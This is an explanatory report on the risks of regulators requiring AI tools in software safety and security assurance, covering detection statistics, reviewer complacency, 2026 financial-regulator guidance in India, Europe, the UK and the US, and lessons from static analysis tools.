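# Risks when regulators require AI tools as part of safety assurance

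## What a required test can and cannot show

Safety assurance means gathering evidence that a system is safe enough to use. Makers of aircraft, medical devices and banking software all do some of it, often because a regulator requires it. Much of the work is looking for faults before they hurt someone or let an attacker in. Many rules let a firm decide how to look. Others name a kind of tool that the firm must use, and some regulators now ask firms to use artificial intelligence (AI) to test their systems. Whether such a rule makes anyone safer depends on how good the tool is, what firms did before the rule, and what their staff stop doing after it.

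*Security assurance*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" that a security or privacy claim holds. *System Assurance (glossary)*, an entry in the systems engineering reference SEBoK, gives a more ambitious NATO definition from 2010, which requires justified confidence that a system works as intended and is free of exploitable vulnerabilities. No amount of testing can establish that a large program has no vulnerabilities, which are software faults that an attacker can exploit. In practice, then, assurance means justified confidence, backed by evidence, that a system is *acceptably* safe or secure.

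Engineers often set out the grounds for a safety claim in an assurance case, which NIST defines as a document that supports a claim with argument, evidence and explicit assumptions. A tool's report is one item of that evidence. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for reforming the practice, adds that the case should record its "defeaters", the reasons the claim might be wrong, and the answers to them. If the report lists no faults, the obvious defeater is that the program may have a kind of fault the tool cannot detect.

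### Rules about tools, processes and results

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by the stage of a firm's work that they regulate. A performance-based rule sets a result, such as a limit on workers' exposure to a chemical, and leaves the method to the firm. A management-based rule requires a process. For example, since 1996 American meat and poultry plants have had to identify their own hazards, set limits at critical points, monitor them and keep records, but the plants choose the limits and the equipment. A technology-based rule specifies the equipment or the steps, so a requirement to use a particular kind of testing tool is technology-based.

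In their analysis, a regulator should require specific results if it can measure them cheaply. It can require a specific technology if firms are much alike and their technology is stable. If neither condition holds, requiring a process is most likely to work.

Nobody can count the software faults that nobody has found, software firms differ enormously, and the tools keep changing. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested AI review agents, which read a proposed code change and list its faults, on 1,000 changes to open-source software that each contained a known bug. The best model found 47.7% of the bugs in February 2026, and its successor found 71.9% in July. A rule naming the February model would have been out of date within five months. A rule naming only a kind of tool would stay current longer, but a firm could comply by buying the worst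 tool of that kind.

Coglianese and Lazer note that requiring a technology, even a good one, can remove a firm's incentive to look for something better. They also note that firms which must install particular pollution controls may come to rely on them and neglect changes that would use less of the pollutant. The software equivalent is a firm that scans its code for faults but makes no effort to write fewer of them.

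Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argue for regulating AI itself through process rules, because they think its uses and harms are too varied for fixed limits. They read the European Union's AI Act as partly a set of process rules because it requires continuous risk management throughout a high-risk system's life, although it also prescribes properties of the training data. They also cite evidence that required processes can work. Toxic air pollution fell in US states that made firms plan for prevention, and foodborne illness fell after the food-safety rules came in. These results are encouraging for regulation in general, but they don't show that rules requiring a specific tool work.

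### What a clean report is worth

Three terms describe how well any check performs. Its detection rate, also called sensitivity or recall, is the share of real faults that it finds. A missed fault, or false negative, is a real fault that it does not report. A false alarm, or false positive, is a reported fault that is not real.

Suppose a program has a 30% chance of containing a critical fault, and a tool with no false alarms finds such a fault half the time. If the firm runs the tool and it finds nothing, the chance that the program contains the fault falls to about 18%.

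Picture 1,000 such programs. The fault is present in 300, and the tool finds it in 150 of them. The other 150 get a clean report, and so do all 700 sound programs. Of 850 clean reports, then, 150 conceal a critical fault, which is 17.6%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer:

P(fault | clean) = P(clean | fault) × P(fault) / P(clean) = (0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.7) = 0.15 / 0.85 ≈ 0.176

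For a starting probability *p* and a detection rate *d*, the chance that remains is *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

So the clean report is real evidence, but far from a guarantee. It multiplies the odds of a fault by the share of faults the tool misses, here one half, so the result depends heavily on the starting odds. Two firms can give the regulator the same clean report, yet the chance of a critical fault drops from 5% to 2.6% for a carefully built program and only from 80% to 67% for a sloppy one.

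With a better tool, one that has the 71.9% detection rate Yang and colleagues measured, the 30% falls to 10.7% rather than 17.6%. But a detection rate depends on the faults used to measure it. The same agent found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before the change went into the main code, but only 64.2% of those that people noticed afterwards, which are the ones a second check is meant to catch. On two private industrial codebases, the agents' performance dropped by as much as 25.5%, partly because more of the bugs there required knowledge of the wider project.

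False alarms make both clean reports and alarms less reliable. If the tool in the example also raises an alarm on one in ten sound programs, the chance of a fault after a clean report rises to 19.2%. Only 68% of alarms are correct, so someone has to check each one. That work can force a scheme to close. According to *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), the maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, closed their reward scheme for reported vulnerabilities after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%.

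Running the tool again may not help much, because repeated runs are often not independent. Five clean reports would cut the 30% chance of a fault to 1.3% only if each run had its own 50% chance of finding it. In an experiment in *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), an AI reviewer examined a short function that used the wrong method of interpolation. All five runs flagged an unrelated assumption about sorting and declared the function correct. The error lay in a convention that the code did not state, so another run had nothing to find, and the five reports together provided no more evidence than one.

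### When reviewers ease off

Few firms rely on a tool alone, and people usually review the code as well. In *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003) treat the person and the machine as one system, and the aim is to estimate that system's chance of failure.

If reviewers catch 60% of faults, they miss 40%. Adding an independent tool that catches 50% of faults cuts the misses to 20%. But if the reviewers relax because they know the tool is there, and catch only 20% of faults, they miss 80%. The tool still catches half of those, as advertised, but 40% of faults get through, the same share as before the firm bought it.

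In general, if reviewers catch a share *h* without the tool and the tool catches a share *t*, the gain has vanished once the reviewers' own rate has fallen to *r*, where

(1 − *r*)(1 − *t*) = 1 − *h*, so *r* = (*h* − *t*) / (1 − *t*)

Below *r*, the requirement has made things worse. The table gives *r* for a few cases.

| Reviewers' rate without the tool | Tool catches 30% | Tool catches 50% | Tool catches 70% |
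|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 43% | 20% | no break-even point |
| 80% | 71% | 60% | 33% |
| 90% | 86% | 80% | 67% |

The better the reviewers are, the less their catch rate can fall before the tool's benefit is gone. A team that catches 90% of faults loses the whole benefit of a 50% tool if it slides to 80%, a drop few managers would notice. In the top right cell, the tool alone beats the reviewers, so the two together can't do worse than the reviewers did before, though slacking can still lose most of the gain. The formula also assumes that the tool does as well on the faults reviewers miss as on the rest. If people and the tool tend to miss the same faults, a smaller drop in the reviewers' catch rate is enough to cancel the benefit.

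There is a real experiment close to this example. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, had 29 developers carry out 72 reviews of small programs with planted defects, most of them problems of maintainability rather than wrong behaviour. In some reviews the developers began from scratch, and in others from a review by GPT-4, then a leading model. The median was 50% of planted defects found either way, even though GPT-4's reviews already listed 42% of them on average. Had the developers searched as well as they did unaided, and independently of the tool, the total should have been around 70%. (That sets a median beside a mean, so it is a rough figure.)

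The reviewers who had the tool saved no time, so "relax" may be the wrong word for what they did. They focused on the code the tool flagged, and their comments covered 371 distinct lines, compared with 484 in the unaided reviews. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing people the automated review only after they have submitted their own, which a rule could easily require.

The benefit of an AI tool does not usually disappear completely like that, though. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone, by about half a standard deviation. But in the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by about a third of a standard deviation. Results varied a great deal between experiments. The default expectation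 is that users will get some of the tool's benefit, but not all of it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) offers a theoretical reason for part of the loss: the more a person's knowledge overlaps with the AI's, the narrower the range of AI ability in which the pair does better than either alone.

Better tools alone may not fix this. According to *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), Bastani and Cachon showed in 2025 that it can become harder to give human overseers a reason to stay vigilant as an AI becomes more reliable.

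### Firms that would otherwise test nothing

These risks apply to firms that already review their work for faults. Where nobody does, the tool can't make reviewers less careful, and one that catches half of all faults prevents half of them, provided someone fixes what it reports.

Such firms are common. In the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026*, only 52% of 2,112 businesses had taken any of the listed steps to identify cyber risks in the previous twelve months. Just 18% had carried out a vulnerability audit, and 13% had done penetration testing, in which testers attack the firm's own systems. Among large businesses, 91% had taken at least one step, so most of those that had taken none were smaller. The survey covers businesses of every sort, few of which write software for others, but it shows how little checking happens when it is voluntary. Advice has limited effect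 too, since 46% of the businesses that had come across government guidance did nothing in response.

The best argument for requiring a tool is that it brings checking to firms that do none, and this gain can outweigh a good deal of relaxed reviewing elsewhere. Suppose half the firms in an industry check nothing, half have reviewers who catch 60% of faults, and all have equal numbers of faults. The industry misses 70% of them. If a regulator then requires every firm to use a tool that catches 50%, and the careful firms' reviewers stop checking entirely, the industry misses 50%, but the careful firms go from missing 40% to missing 50%. Whether this is worthwhile depends on which firms were careful, and it probably isn't if they run the payment networks and the power grid.

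### How a requirement can fail

False confidence is believing a system is safer than the evidence supports. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, describe how safety activities can provide unwarranted assurance, and find this both in past accidents and in everyday safety work. It can occur even if nobody's checking gets worse. A board has false confidence if it reads the clean report in the example as "no critical fault" when the chance of one is 17.6%. To detect false confidence, investigators need to compare people's stated confidence with the number of faults actually present, whether planted or discovered later. *GitHub's Copilot Code Review* (2025) describes an earlier experiment of this kind, in which developers with an AI assistant were more likely to submit insecure code but were often more confident in it. Tufano and colleagues, by contrast,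 found that the automated review did not change reviewers' confidence, so the effect needs to be measured in each setting.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a tool's output, or its lack of warnings, instead of checking for oneself. With a required test, the danger lies in relying on the lack of warnings. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why Are People’s Decisions Sometimes Worse with Computer Support?*, give the example of an operator who fails to react to a hazard because the computer raised no alert. Overall scores can hide the effect, because a person and a tool together may find more faults even as the person gets worse at finding them. A study can reveal it by looking only at the faults the tool misses and checking whether people catch fewer of them with the tool than without it. As of October 2026, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) still listed automation bias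 among reviewers of AI-written code as a subject that needs controlled and field studies.

Monoculture is wide dependence on the same tool, or on closely similar ones, so that one weakness affects many users. Even if every firm judged its own risk correctly and every reviewer worked as hard as ever, the same faults would survive everywhere, and an attacker who learned to exploit one could use it against the whole industry. Detecting monoculture requires a record of which tools firms use and which AI models underlie them, together with a trial of those tools on a common set of planted faults, to see whether they miss the same ones more often than expected by chance. Even *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues that AI agents supersede human inspection, acknowledges that a model family reviewing its own code may overlook the vulnerabilities it tends to write. Its general remedy for missed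 defects is to use several independent agents, potentially based on different models.

Using more AI agents does not by itself prevent errors. *Refute-or-Promote* describes a case in which more than 80 agents, some instructed to attack the finding, unanimously endorsed a vulnerability in the encryption library OpenSSL. One practical test showed that the vulnerability did not exist. A single firm cannot detect a monoculture from its own records, so the regulator that imposed the requirement has to check for one.

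## Regulators' instructions to use AI in security testing, 2026

In spring 2026, financial regulators began telling firms how to prepare for AI models that find software vulnerabilities, and several raised the option of using such models for defence. The best-known model was Claude Mythos, from the American company Anthropic. According to All About Fintech (2026), an Indian newsletter, Mythos found a vulnerability that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. It can also carry out a 32-step attack on a company network by itself.

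Regulators worried mainly that AI would leave firms too little time to fix vulnerabilities. A firm that scans its systems every few months and takes weeks to install a fix relies on attackers being slow too. *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026), a letter from the European Central Bank (ECB) to banks, warns that new models can find vulnerabilities and write working exploits (programs that use a vulnerability to break in) at unprecedented speed.

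The instructions that followed differ in how strongly they call for AI tools. A firm without a tool is breaking a rule if the regulator requires it, but only has to explain why it lacks the tool if the regulator expects it. A regulator may also simply permit the tool under certain conditions. None of the main 2026 texts unconditionally requires firms to test with AI.

### India

The strictest wording is from the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), which regulates the country's securities markets. SEBI addressed its *Advisory on Emerging Advanced Artificial Intelligence (AI) Tools for Vulnerability Detection* (5 May 2026) to stock exchanges, brokers, mutual funds, credit rating agencies and more than a dozen other kinds of firm. In item 2 of the annex, SEBI tells them to assess their vulnerabilities using "conventional and suitable AI based Vulnerability Assessment Tools where possible".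 In item 10, it says they all "need to prepare a long-term plan" for using AI to detect vulnerabilities and respond to them autonomously.

SEBI issued the circular under section 11(1) of its founding Act, so it carries more weight than informal advice. But SEBI calls the annex an advisory and attaches no deadline or penalty to the AI items. The circular says eligible firms "shall" speed up joining a shared monitoring centre set up by the two big exchanges, but it asks for AI tools only "where possible", so a broker that finds no suitable tool within its budget can justify not using one. SEBI therefore comes close to requiring the long-term plan, but it only expects firms to use the tools.

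SEBI wants firms to use AI tools alongside "conventional" scanners, so a firm that follows the advice won't drop a scanner that already works. In the same circular, SEBI warns that the AI tools may raise concerns about data confidentiality and the reliability of their outputs.

The Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank, is harder to classify. It issued an advisory to commercial banks on 27 April and another to non-bank payment operators on 1 June. All About Fintech lists "AI-led adversarial testing" among the core obligations and argues that a bank that keeps AI out of its systems cannot comply. Inshorts' news digest *RBI asks banks to assess AI risks, prepare action plan by June-end* also describes AI-powered tests as required, and the security company Threatcop includes AI-driven tests among five actions for firms.

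KPMG's *RBI advisory on AI-ACT&RS* (2026) summarises the advisory clause by clause. Clause 4.3 covers faster vulnerability assessment and patching for critical and exposed systems, and clause 4.4 covers breach simulations and red-team exercises, in which friendly attackers test a firm's defences. KPMG mentions no AI tools under either clause. AI tools for security work appear in clause 4.6, which is mostly about preventing data leaks. Staff may use them only through approved and controlled arrangements. Under clause 5.5, firms must validate AI outputs before using them in production.

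KPMG's summary is the better evidence because it goes through the advisory by clause number, and a consultancy that sells help with AI compliance had little reason to omit a duty to test with AI. The other three accounts list very similar duties, so they may all derive from one news report. They could also reflect a further instruction from the RBI, since Threatcop's account includes cooperative banks and credit information companies, which KPMG's does not. The exact wording can't be confirmed from a paraphrase, but the RBI most likely permits AI testing under conditions rather than requiring it.

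### Europe and the United Kingdom

Claudia Buch, who chairs the ECB's Supervisory Board, sent her letter on 7 July to the chief executives of the large banks that the ECB supervises directly. In item 2 of its first annex, she suggests that banks prioritise their vulnerability scanning, and says this "could be complemented by the use of AI-based tools" where appropriate. Banks that use such tools should first thoroughly assess the benefits and risks, then keep safeguards and human oversight in place.

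Buch goes slightly further in the body of the letter, asking each bank for an action plan by 31 October that covers short-term priorities, including "AI-enabled defensive capabilities". The matching item in the annex, however, describes only better monitoring of logs and network traffic and doesn't mention AI. A bank could probably satisfy its supervisors without buying an AI scanner, but they would question a plan that left out AI entirely. This is mostly what Coglianese and Lazer call management-based regulation, because the ECB asks for a plan and lets the bank choose the tools.

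On 15 May, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Bank of England and the Treasury said in a joint statement that firms "should consider" automated and AI-enabled defences. A footnote says they do not intend to introduce new expectations. Few compliance departments will ignore the statement, however, which Baker McKenzie's *FCA reinforces supervisory expectations for frontier AI* (2026) describes as a clear signal of how the FCA expects firms to apply its existing rules.

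On 19 November the Bank, the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank that supervises banks and insurers, published "effective practices" on AI. According to Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch* (2026), the practices are non-binding and separate from the consultation on cyber resilience that the regulators opened at the same time. Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, said, "Our response shouldn't always be more rules." Firms may use AI to look for weaknesses, but they need to validate the outputs, and human oversight must be "capable of changing outcomes". The section on mammography discusses whether people can provide such oversight.

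### The United States

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Its measures include an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse and wider access to AI defensive tools for state and local authorities (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*). The instructions are for federal agencies, and the framework for AI developers is voluntary. The order is therefore mainly an attempt to supply defenders with AI tools, and doesn't belong on the scale in the same way as the others.

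Eight days later the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which requires federal agencies to prioritise patches by whether a device faces the public internet, whether attackers already exploit the vulnerability, whether an attack can be automated and how much damage it would do. Agencies must also keep their networks open to CISA's scanners and confirm their exposed addresses every quarter. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, gives 7 December 2026 as the deadline for the new patching timelines. FedRAMP (2026), which authorises cloud services for government use, set the same date for its own rules on detecting and handling vulnerabilities to become mandatory.

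Agencies have to accept a particular scanning service, which is a tool requirement, but none of the key actions in CISA's announcement calls for an AI tool.

| Instruction | Legal force | AI in security testing | Proof | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEBI circular, 5 May | Issued under statutory powers, but called an advisory | Use AI tools "where possible"; prepare a long-term plan | No separate proof for the AI items | Tool expected; plan close to required |
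| RBI advisories, 27 April and 1 June | Supervisory advisories | Only through approved arrangements, on KPMG's account | Board-approved gap assessment and action plan by 30 June, on All About Fintech's account | Probably permitted under conditions |
| ECB letter, 7 July | Supervisory letter | "Could" complement scanning after an assessment | Action plan by 31 October | Permitted under conditions |
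| UK practices, 19 November | Non-binding | "May" help, with validated outputs | None | Permitted under conditions |
| US executive order, 2 June | Directs federal agencies | Wider access to AI defensive tools | None from private firms | Offered |
| CISA directive 26-04, 10 June | Binding on federal agencies | No AI tool among the key actions | Quarterly confirmation of exposed addresses | Scanning required, AI not |

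None of these texts strictly requires AI tools in security testing. SEBI's item 2 comes closest, but it includes an exception. The text with the most legal force lists no AI tool among its key actions. A stricter rule may exist elsewhere, perhaps from a smaller regulator or in a supervisor's private correspondence with a bank.

### What a firm could do and still comply

SEBI's item 2 requires a "suitable" model, but SEBI doesn't define that word or specify how many times to run the model, how much of the code to cover or what counts as a pass. Nothing in the annex prevents a small brokerage from running an inexpensive model once over the code for its login page, getting a clean report and filing it, though SEBI's older cybersecurity framework still governs the assessment as a whole.

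That clean report would be very weak evidence that the firm's code is safe. If the login page is a tenth of the code, and the model catches half of the faults in whatever it reads, the run has a 5% chance of catching a critical fault that could be anywhere in the code. By the formula in the previous section, a clean report lowers the chance of such a fault from 30% to 28.9%. A board that heard only "we tested with AI and found nothing" could easily think the risk had fallen much further.

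Other regulators suggest where to start. The British authorities want continuous monitoring that begins with systems visible from outside and works inwards, and Buch also puts internet-facing systems first. Neither says when a firm has checked enough. The British authorities also warn that AI systems can give different results when they repeat an assessment, but Financial News reports no minimum number of runs. Measurements of this variation appear in a later section.

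The safeguards also do more to catch false alarms than missed faults. Validating a tool's outputs means checking the vulnerabilities it reports, which weeds out false alarms but can't reveal faults the tool missed. To estimate missed faults, a firm has to try the tool on code with known faults and count how many it finds, and none of these regulators explicitly asks for that. The ECB comes nearest, because a thorough assessment of a tool's benefits could include such a trial. The RBI may eventually go further. According to the Data Security Council of India's *Brief on RBI's Draft Guidance* (2026), separate draft guidance on models would require firms to validate every vendor's model independently, whatever the vendor certifies.

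The regulators also don't explain how to interpret the number of vulnerabilities found. If one bank reports 200 and another reports three, a supervisor comparing their plans can't tell whether the second bank has better software, used a worse tool, or examined less code.

Regulators have a good reason not to name a model, since a rule that does so soon goes out of date. They could still ask for evidence by requiring firms to record which model they used, what code it examined, how many times they ran it and how well it detected planted faults. This would take firms some effort, but it would help supervisors distinguish a serious test from one like the brokerage's test of its login page.

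When regulators do ask for proof, they mostly ask for plans. The newsletter All About Fintech predicted that Indian boards would meet the June deadline with papers that prescribed the right controls but showed almost nothing about whether the institution could defend itself. It recommended giving boards test results instead of descriptions of planned tests. This is one commentator's view, based on experience of earlier deadlines, but it fits how the instructions work, because a firm can finish a plan on time without finding any vulnerabilities.

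The ECB has at least two ways to do better. Its supervisors will discuss each plan with the bank and follow its progress, and the ECB will compare the plans across banks and share its conclusions. The comparison could show how many banks depend on the same AI supplier, a danger discussed in the section on the CrowdStrike outage. But Buch doesn't ask banks to name their tools or the underlying models, so supervisors would have to ask for this information separately.

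### Firms that cannot get the strongest models

SEBI's circular has Mythos in its title, but most firms that received it could not use Mythos. Anthropic had restricted access through a programme called Project Glasswing, which All About Fintech described in June 2026 as limited to Apple, JPMorgan Chase and a small number of others. The Indian payment companies Paytm, Razorpay and Pine Labs had asked for access, and most applicants were still waiting. The regulators were also waiting for details. According to Free Press Journal's *RBI says it is prepared for cybersecurity threats from Mythos AI*, Anthropic had by then extended Mythos to selected organisations in more than 15 further countries, including India. The RBI's deputy governor, Swaminathan J, said the bank would work out how to use it "once this opportunity opens up".

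The American executive order may produce a similar divide. *New AI Executive Order Addresses Frontier Models and Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities*, also from Wiley, describes "trusted partners" that will get early access to covered models to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. There is a good case for this, because if a model can find vulnerabilities in a power grid's software, the people who run the grid should see them first. But firms that aren't trusted partners have to wait, even though a regional bank may run much of the same software as a large one.

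A firm without access to a stronger model can use a weaker one, or it can skip AI testing and plead that it wasn't possible. Using the weaker model is usually better, as long as nobody treats its clean report as equivalent to one from a stronger model. The phrase "tested with AI" covers both reports, even though the remaining risk differs. At the detection rates Yang and colleagues measured for ordinary bugs, a 30% chance of a critical fault falls to about 18% after a clean report from their February model and to about 11% after one from its July successor.

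Suppliers can do some of the testing that banks can't do themselves. While Mythos was unavailable to them, the technology companies Infosys and TCS used Claude Opus 4.7, another Anthropic model, to test their systems, including Finacle, the core banking software at many Indian financial institutions. If testing leads to a fix in Finacle, every bank that installs the fix benefits, including those that could never afford the test. However, a supplier's test doesn't cover what each bank has built or configured for itself. SEBI tells exchanges and depositories to have their approved software vendors assess the risks from AI vulnerability detection and add safeguards, but it doesn't tell the vendors to test with AI.

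Some firms may not want access to advanced AI systems. In Outlook Business' *RBI moves to shield banks from emerging AI threats*, industry experts report that firms are asking whether these systems could expose their internal architecture or sensitive information. A bank that sends its source code to an outside model has to trust the provider with details of its defences. The RBI's insistence on approved arrangements therefore makes sense, even though it slows down testing.

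*Frontier AI cyber resilience*, a September 2026 FCA review, is encouraging for firms with less advanced models. Firms testing the most advanced models told the FCA that the value they got depended less on the model than on the tools, controls and expertise around it. Without these, the models could produce many findings that were technically possible but hard to validate or act on.

This testimony is useful but weaker than it looks. The FCA summarised what firms had told it and did not measure how many vulnerabilities each model found. If all of these firms had models of similar strength, most of the differences between them would come from something else. A skilled team may well get more from an average model than a careless team gets from the best one, but the skilled team might still find more with the best model.

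### The argument from attackers' use of AI

The regulators encourage AI tools mainly because attackers have them or soon will. In their May statement, the British authorities said that current models can do more than a skilled practitioner could, faster and at lower cost. They want firms to consider AI-enabled defences so that firms can act about as fast as AI-driven attacks. By November they were warning that attackers could exploit vulnerabilities within hours or days, rather than the weeks or months they once needed.

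If Anthropic keeps Mythos away from ordinary firms, it presumably keeps it away from ordinary criminals too, so a firm that tests with generally available models is about as well equipped as most of its attackers. The danger is greater if a hostile government has a comparable model or if criminals steal one. Reported incidents are rising, and October 2026 had the second-highest monthly total reported to the FCA in five years. That total covers all kinds of cyber incidents, so it doesn't show how many attackers used AI.

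Even so, a strong version of the argument doesn't need a tool that finds everything. Suppose a system has 20 vulnerabilities, and a firm uses a model to find 10 of them and fixes those. If an attacker runs the same model and it finds the same 10, the attacker gains nothing. If the attacker's model instead finds a random half of the original 20, it will find about five of the 10 that remain. In this case, similarity between tools helps the defender, because a tool protects best against attackers whose tools miss the same vulnerabilities. That protection can weaken when an attacker tries a different tool.

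The firm also has to fix what it finds. British regulators themselves warned that access to advanced AI "does not automatically create or enhance effective cyber defence". Firms told the FCA that AI was speeding up the discovery of vulnerabilities beyond their capacity to respond. Even after experts had discounted a substantial share of the findings, the genuine ones could overwhelm the engineers fixing them. A firm that learns of 40 real vulnerabilities in a week, and can fix 10 a month, will need four months to fix them all. If attackers can exploit them within days, most of the benefit depends on choosing the right 10 to fix first.

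CISA had the same worry about AI but responded differently, by telling agencies which vulnerabilities to fix first and how quickly. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* connects the directive to the growing number of vulnerabilities that AI identifies and the shrinking time to fix them. Wiley's lawyers point out that the guidance doesn't address vulnerabilities that have no patch, or those that attackers exploit before CISA has added them to its catalogue. A tool that finds new vulnerabilities would be most useful in those cases. Still, if slow repair is the bottleneck, requiring faster fixes will help more than requiring better detection.

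According to Telangana Today's *AI-enabled cyber attacks biggest near-term challenge for banks, says RBI* (2026), an RBI survey identified AI-enabled attacks as the most important near-term threat to Indian banks. It also found that financial institutions already had robust practices in vulnerability assessment and penetration testing, but needed to improve employee awareness, forensic preparedness and incident response. For those institutions, another way to find vulnerabilities may be a poor use of additional spending. Staff time is also limited, which the ECB recognised when it postponed its annual IT risk questionnaire from September 2026 to February 2027 so that banks could concentrate on the new threat.

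So attackers' use of AI is a good reason for firms to find and fix vulnerabilities faster, which for many will involve an AI tool. It is a weaker reason for regulators to require only the tool. The difficulty is greatest for firms that now check nothing, which the previous section identified as having the most to gain. They probably have plenty of vulnerabilities for a model to find, but they are also the least likely to employ anyone who can tell a real vulnerability from a plausible false report, or who has time to fix it.

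## Static analysis tools in safety-critical and commercial software

Static analysis tools automatically check a program's code for faults without running it, and software firms have long experience of these tools reporting more faults than anyone has time to fix. Engineers use them on the software in cars, aircraft and medical devices, and large internet companies run them on almost every code change. They are the closest precedent for a rule that makes firms test with AI.

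### How a static analyser follows data

Here is a short function in C, a language that lets a program write past the end of the memory it has set aside.

```c
void save_name(struct message *m) {
    char name[32];
    int length = m->length;
    memcpy(name, m->text, length);
}
```

The function reserves 32 bytes for a name and copies text from an incoming message into them. The number of bytes to copy also comes from the message, so the sender chooses it. If the sender sets it to 500 and supplies that much text, `memcpy` writes 468 bytes past the end of `name`, overwriting whatever the program stored there. An attacker who picks those bytes carefully may be able to take control of the program.

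The simplest analysers search the code's text for functions that have often led to bugs, such as `memcpy`. They flag the fourth line, but they would also flag it if the programmer had checked the length first.

A more sophisticated analyser maps the possible paths through the program and works out what values each variable could have at each point. It begins where outsiders' data enters the program and follows that data towards operations where a bad value does harm. In this function, `length` comes from the message, so it could be any number its type allows. Nothing limits it before the copy. The possible values therefore include numbers above 32, and the analyser reports a fault. Now suppose the programmer inserts a line before the copy:

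```c
if (length < 0 || length > 32) return;
```

Past that line, `length` can only be between 0 and 32. Every possible copy fits, so the analyser has nothing to report.

The same method works over much longer sequences of steps. Infer, an analyser that Facebook uses, found a fault in the encryption library OpenSSL by following a missing value through 61 steps, across several levels of functions. A human reviewer would be unlikely to follow every step. The Infer team reported 15 faults to OpenSSL's developers, including this one, and the developers fixed them all.

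### Missed faults against false alarms

Often the check is somewhere else. Another function might accept the message only if its checksum and several other fields agree, and whether this keeps `length` below 33 could depend on arithmetic that the analyser can't resolve. Better engineering can resolve some of these cases but not all of them, because mathematicians have proved that no program can correctly decide such questions for every program. An analyser's developers therefore have to choose what it does when it can't determine the answer.

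Suppose a program contains 1,000 copies like the one above, and 10 of them are unsafe. A text search flags all 1,000. A better analyser shows that 900 are safe and 4 are definitely unsafe, which leaves 96 undecided copies containing the other 6 faults. If it reports the undecided copies, developers get 100 reports, of which 90 are false alarms. If it leaves them out, developers get 4 reports, all correct, and 6 of the 10 faults stay in the program.

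Real tools show the same trade-off between detection and false alarms. *Testing Static Analysis Tools* describes an early comparison in which three text-searching tools had high detection rates and many false alarms, while two more sophisticated tools had lower detection rates and fewer false alarms. One of the sophisticated tools could not distinguish a safe use of a string-copying function from an unsafe one, even in the simplest case. Commercial tools also produce false alarms. According to *Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop* (2025), Reynolds and colleagues identified 27 recurring patterns of false alarm across three commercial analysers.

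A rule that requires "static analysis" lets the firm buy an analyser that produces 100 reports or one that produces 4, or change the settings on a single analyser to get either result.

### Why developers ignore the reports

For *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?* (2013), Johnson, Song and colleagues interviewed 20 developers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Sixteen were professionals at one large company and four were graduate students who had worked in industry. All 20 thought the tools were beneficial, but 14 complained about the output, including the false alarms and the number of warnings, and 17 found the tools hard to adapt to their needs. Nineteen said the tools often failed to explain what was wrong, why it mattered or what to do instead.

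Developers mentioned workflow more than anything else. They disliked waiting for a slow tool to finish and having to leave the program in which they wrote code to look at a list of warnings in another. One said, "if it disrupts your flow, you're not gonna use it." The sample is small and includes only people who had tried the tools, so it can't show how common each complaint is. *Barriers to Using Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools* (2026) reviews the body of research that now exists on the problem.

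Google had much the same trouble on a larger scale. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) describes three failed attempts to get engineers to use FindBugs, a free analyser for Java, in their daily work. In 2006 a team ran it every night and put the results on a web page, which few engineers visited. In May 2009 the company set aside a week for dealing with the warnings. Hundreds of engineers reviewed 3,954 of the 9,473 warnings and filed bug reports for 1,746, but fixed only 640. Many of the warnings were correct, but a good share of the bugs weren't important enough to fix.

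The third attempt showed FindBugs warnings during code review, where a colleague reads each change before it goes into the main code. It ended in 2011, when Google replaced its review software. By then developers had lost confidence in FindBugs because too many warnings seemed useless. Each developer could also filter the warnings, so colleagues on the same project saw different results.

Google's later system, Tricorder, also shows warnings during code review, but the team switches off an analyser if more than about 10% of the responses to it are clicks on "Not useful", and keeps it off until its author improves it. Sadowski and colleagues count a warning as an "effective false positive" if the developer takes no useful action, even if the warning is right. By January 2018 reviewers were clicking "Please fix" more than 5,000 times a day, and "Not useful" only 250 times. Management typically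 did not require anyone to use the tools.

Counting correct warnings as failures led to better warnings. One check warned developers who passed the wrong number of arguments to a text-formatting function. About once a week someone complained that the warning was mistaken, but it was always correct. The function accepted only one kind of placeholder, and the developers had used others. The complaints stopped after the team rewrote the message to explain this restriction.

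However, the 10% limit discourages more advanced checks. Google mostly runs simple ones, partly because advanced ones would need a lot of work to reduce their false alarms. Sadowski and colleagues measure success by the number of defects corrected, which is much better than counting warnings but doesn't show how many serious faults the simple checks miss.

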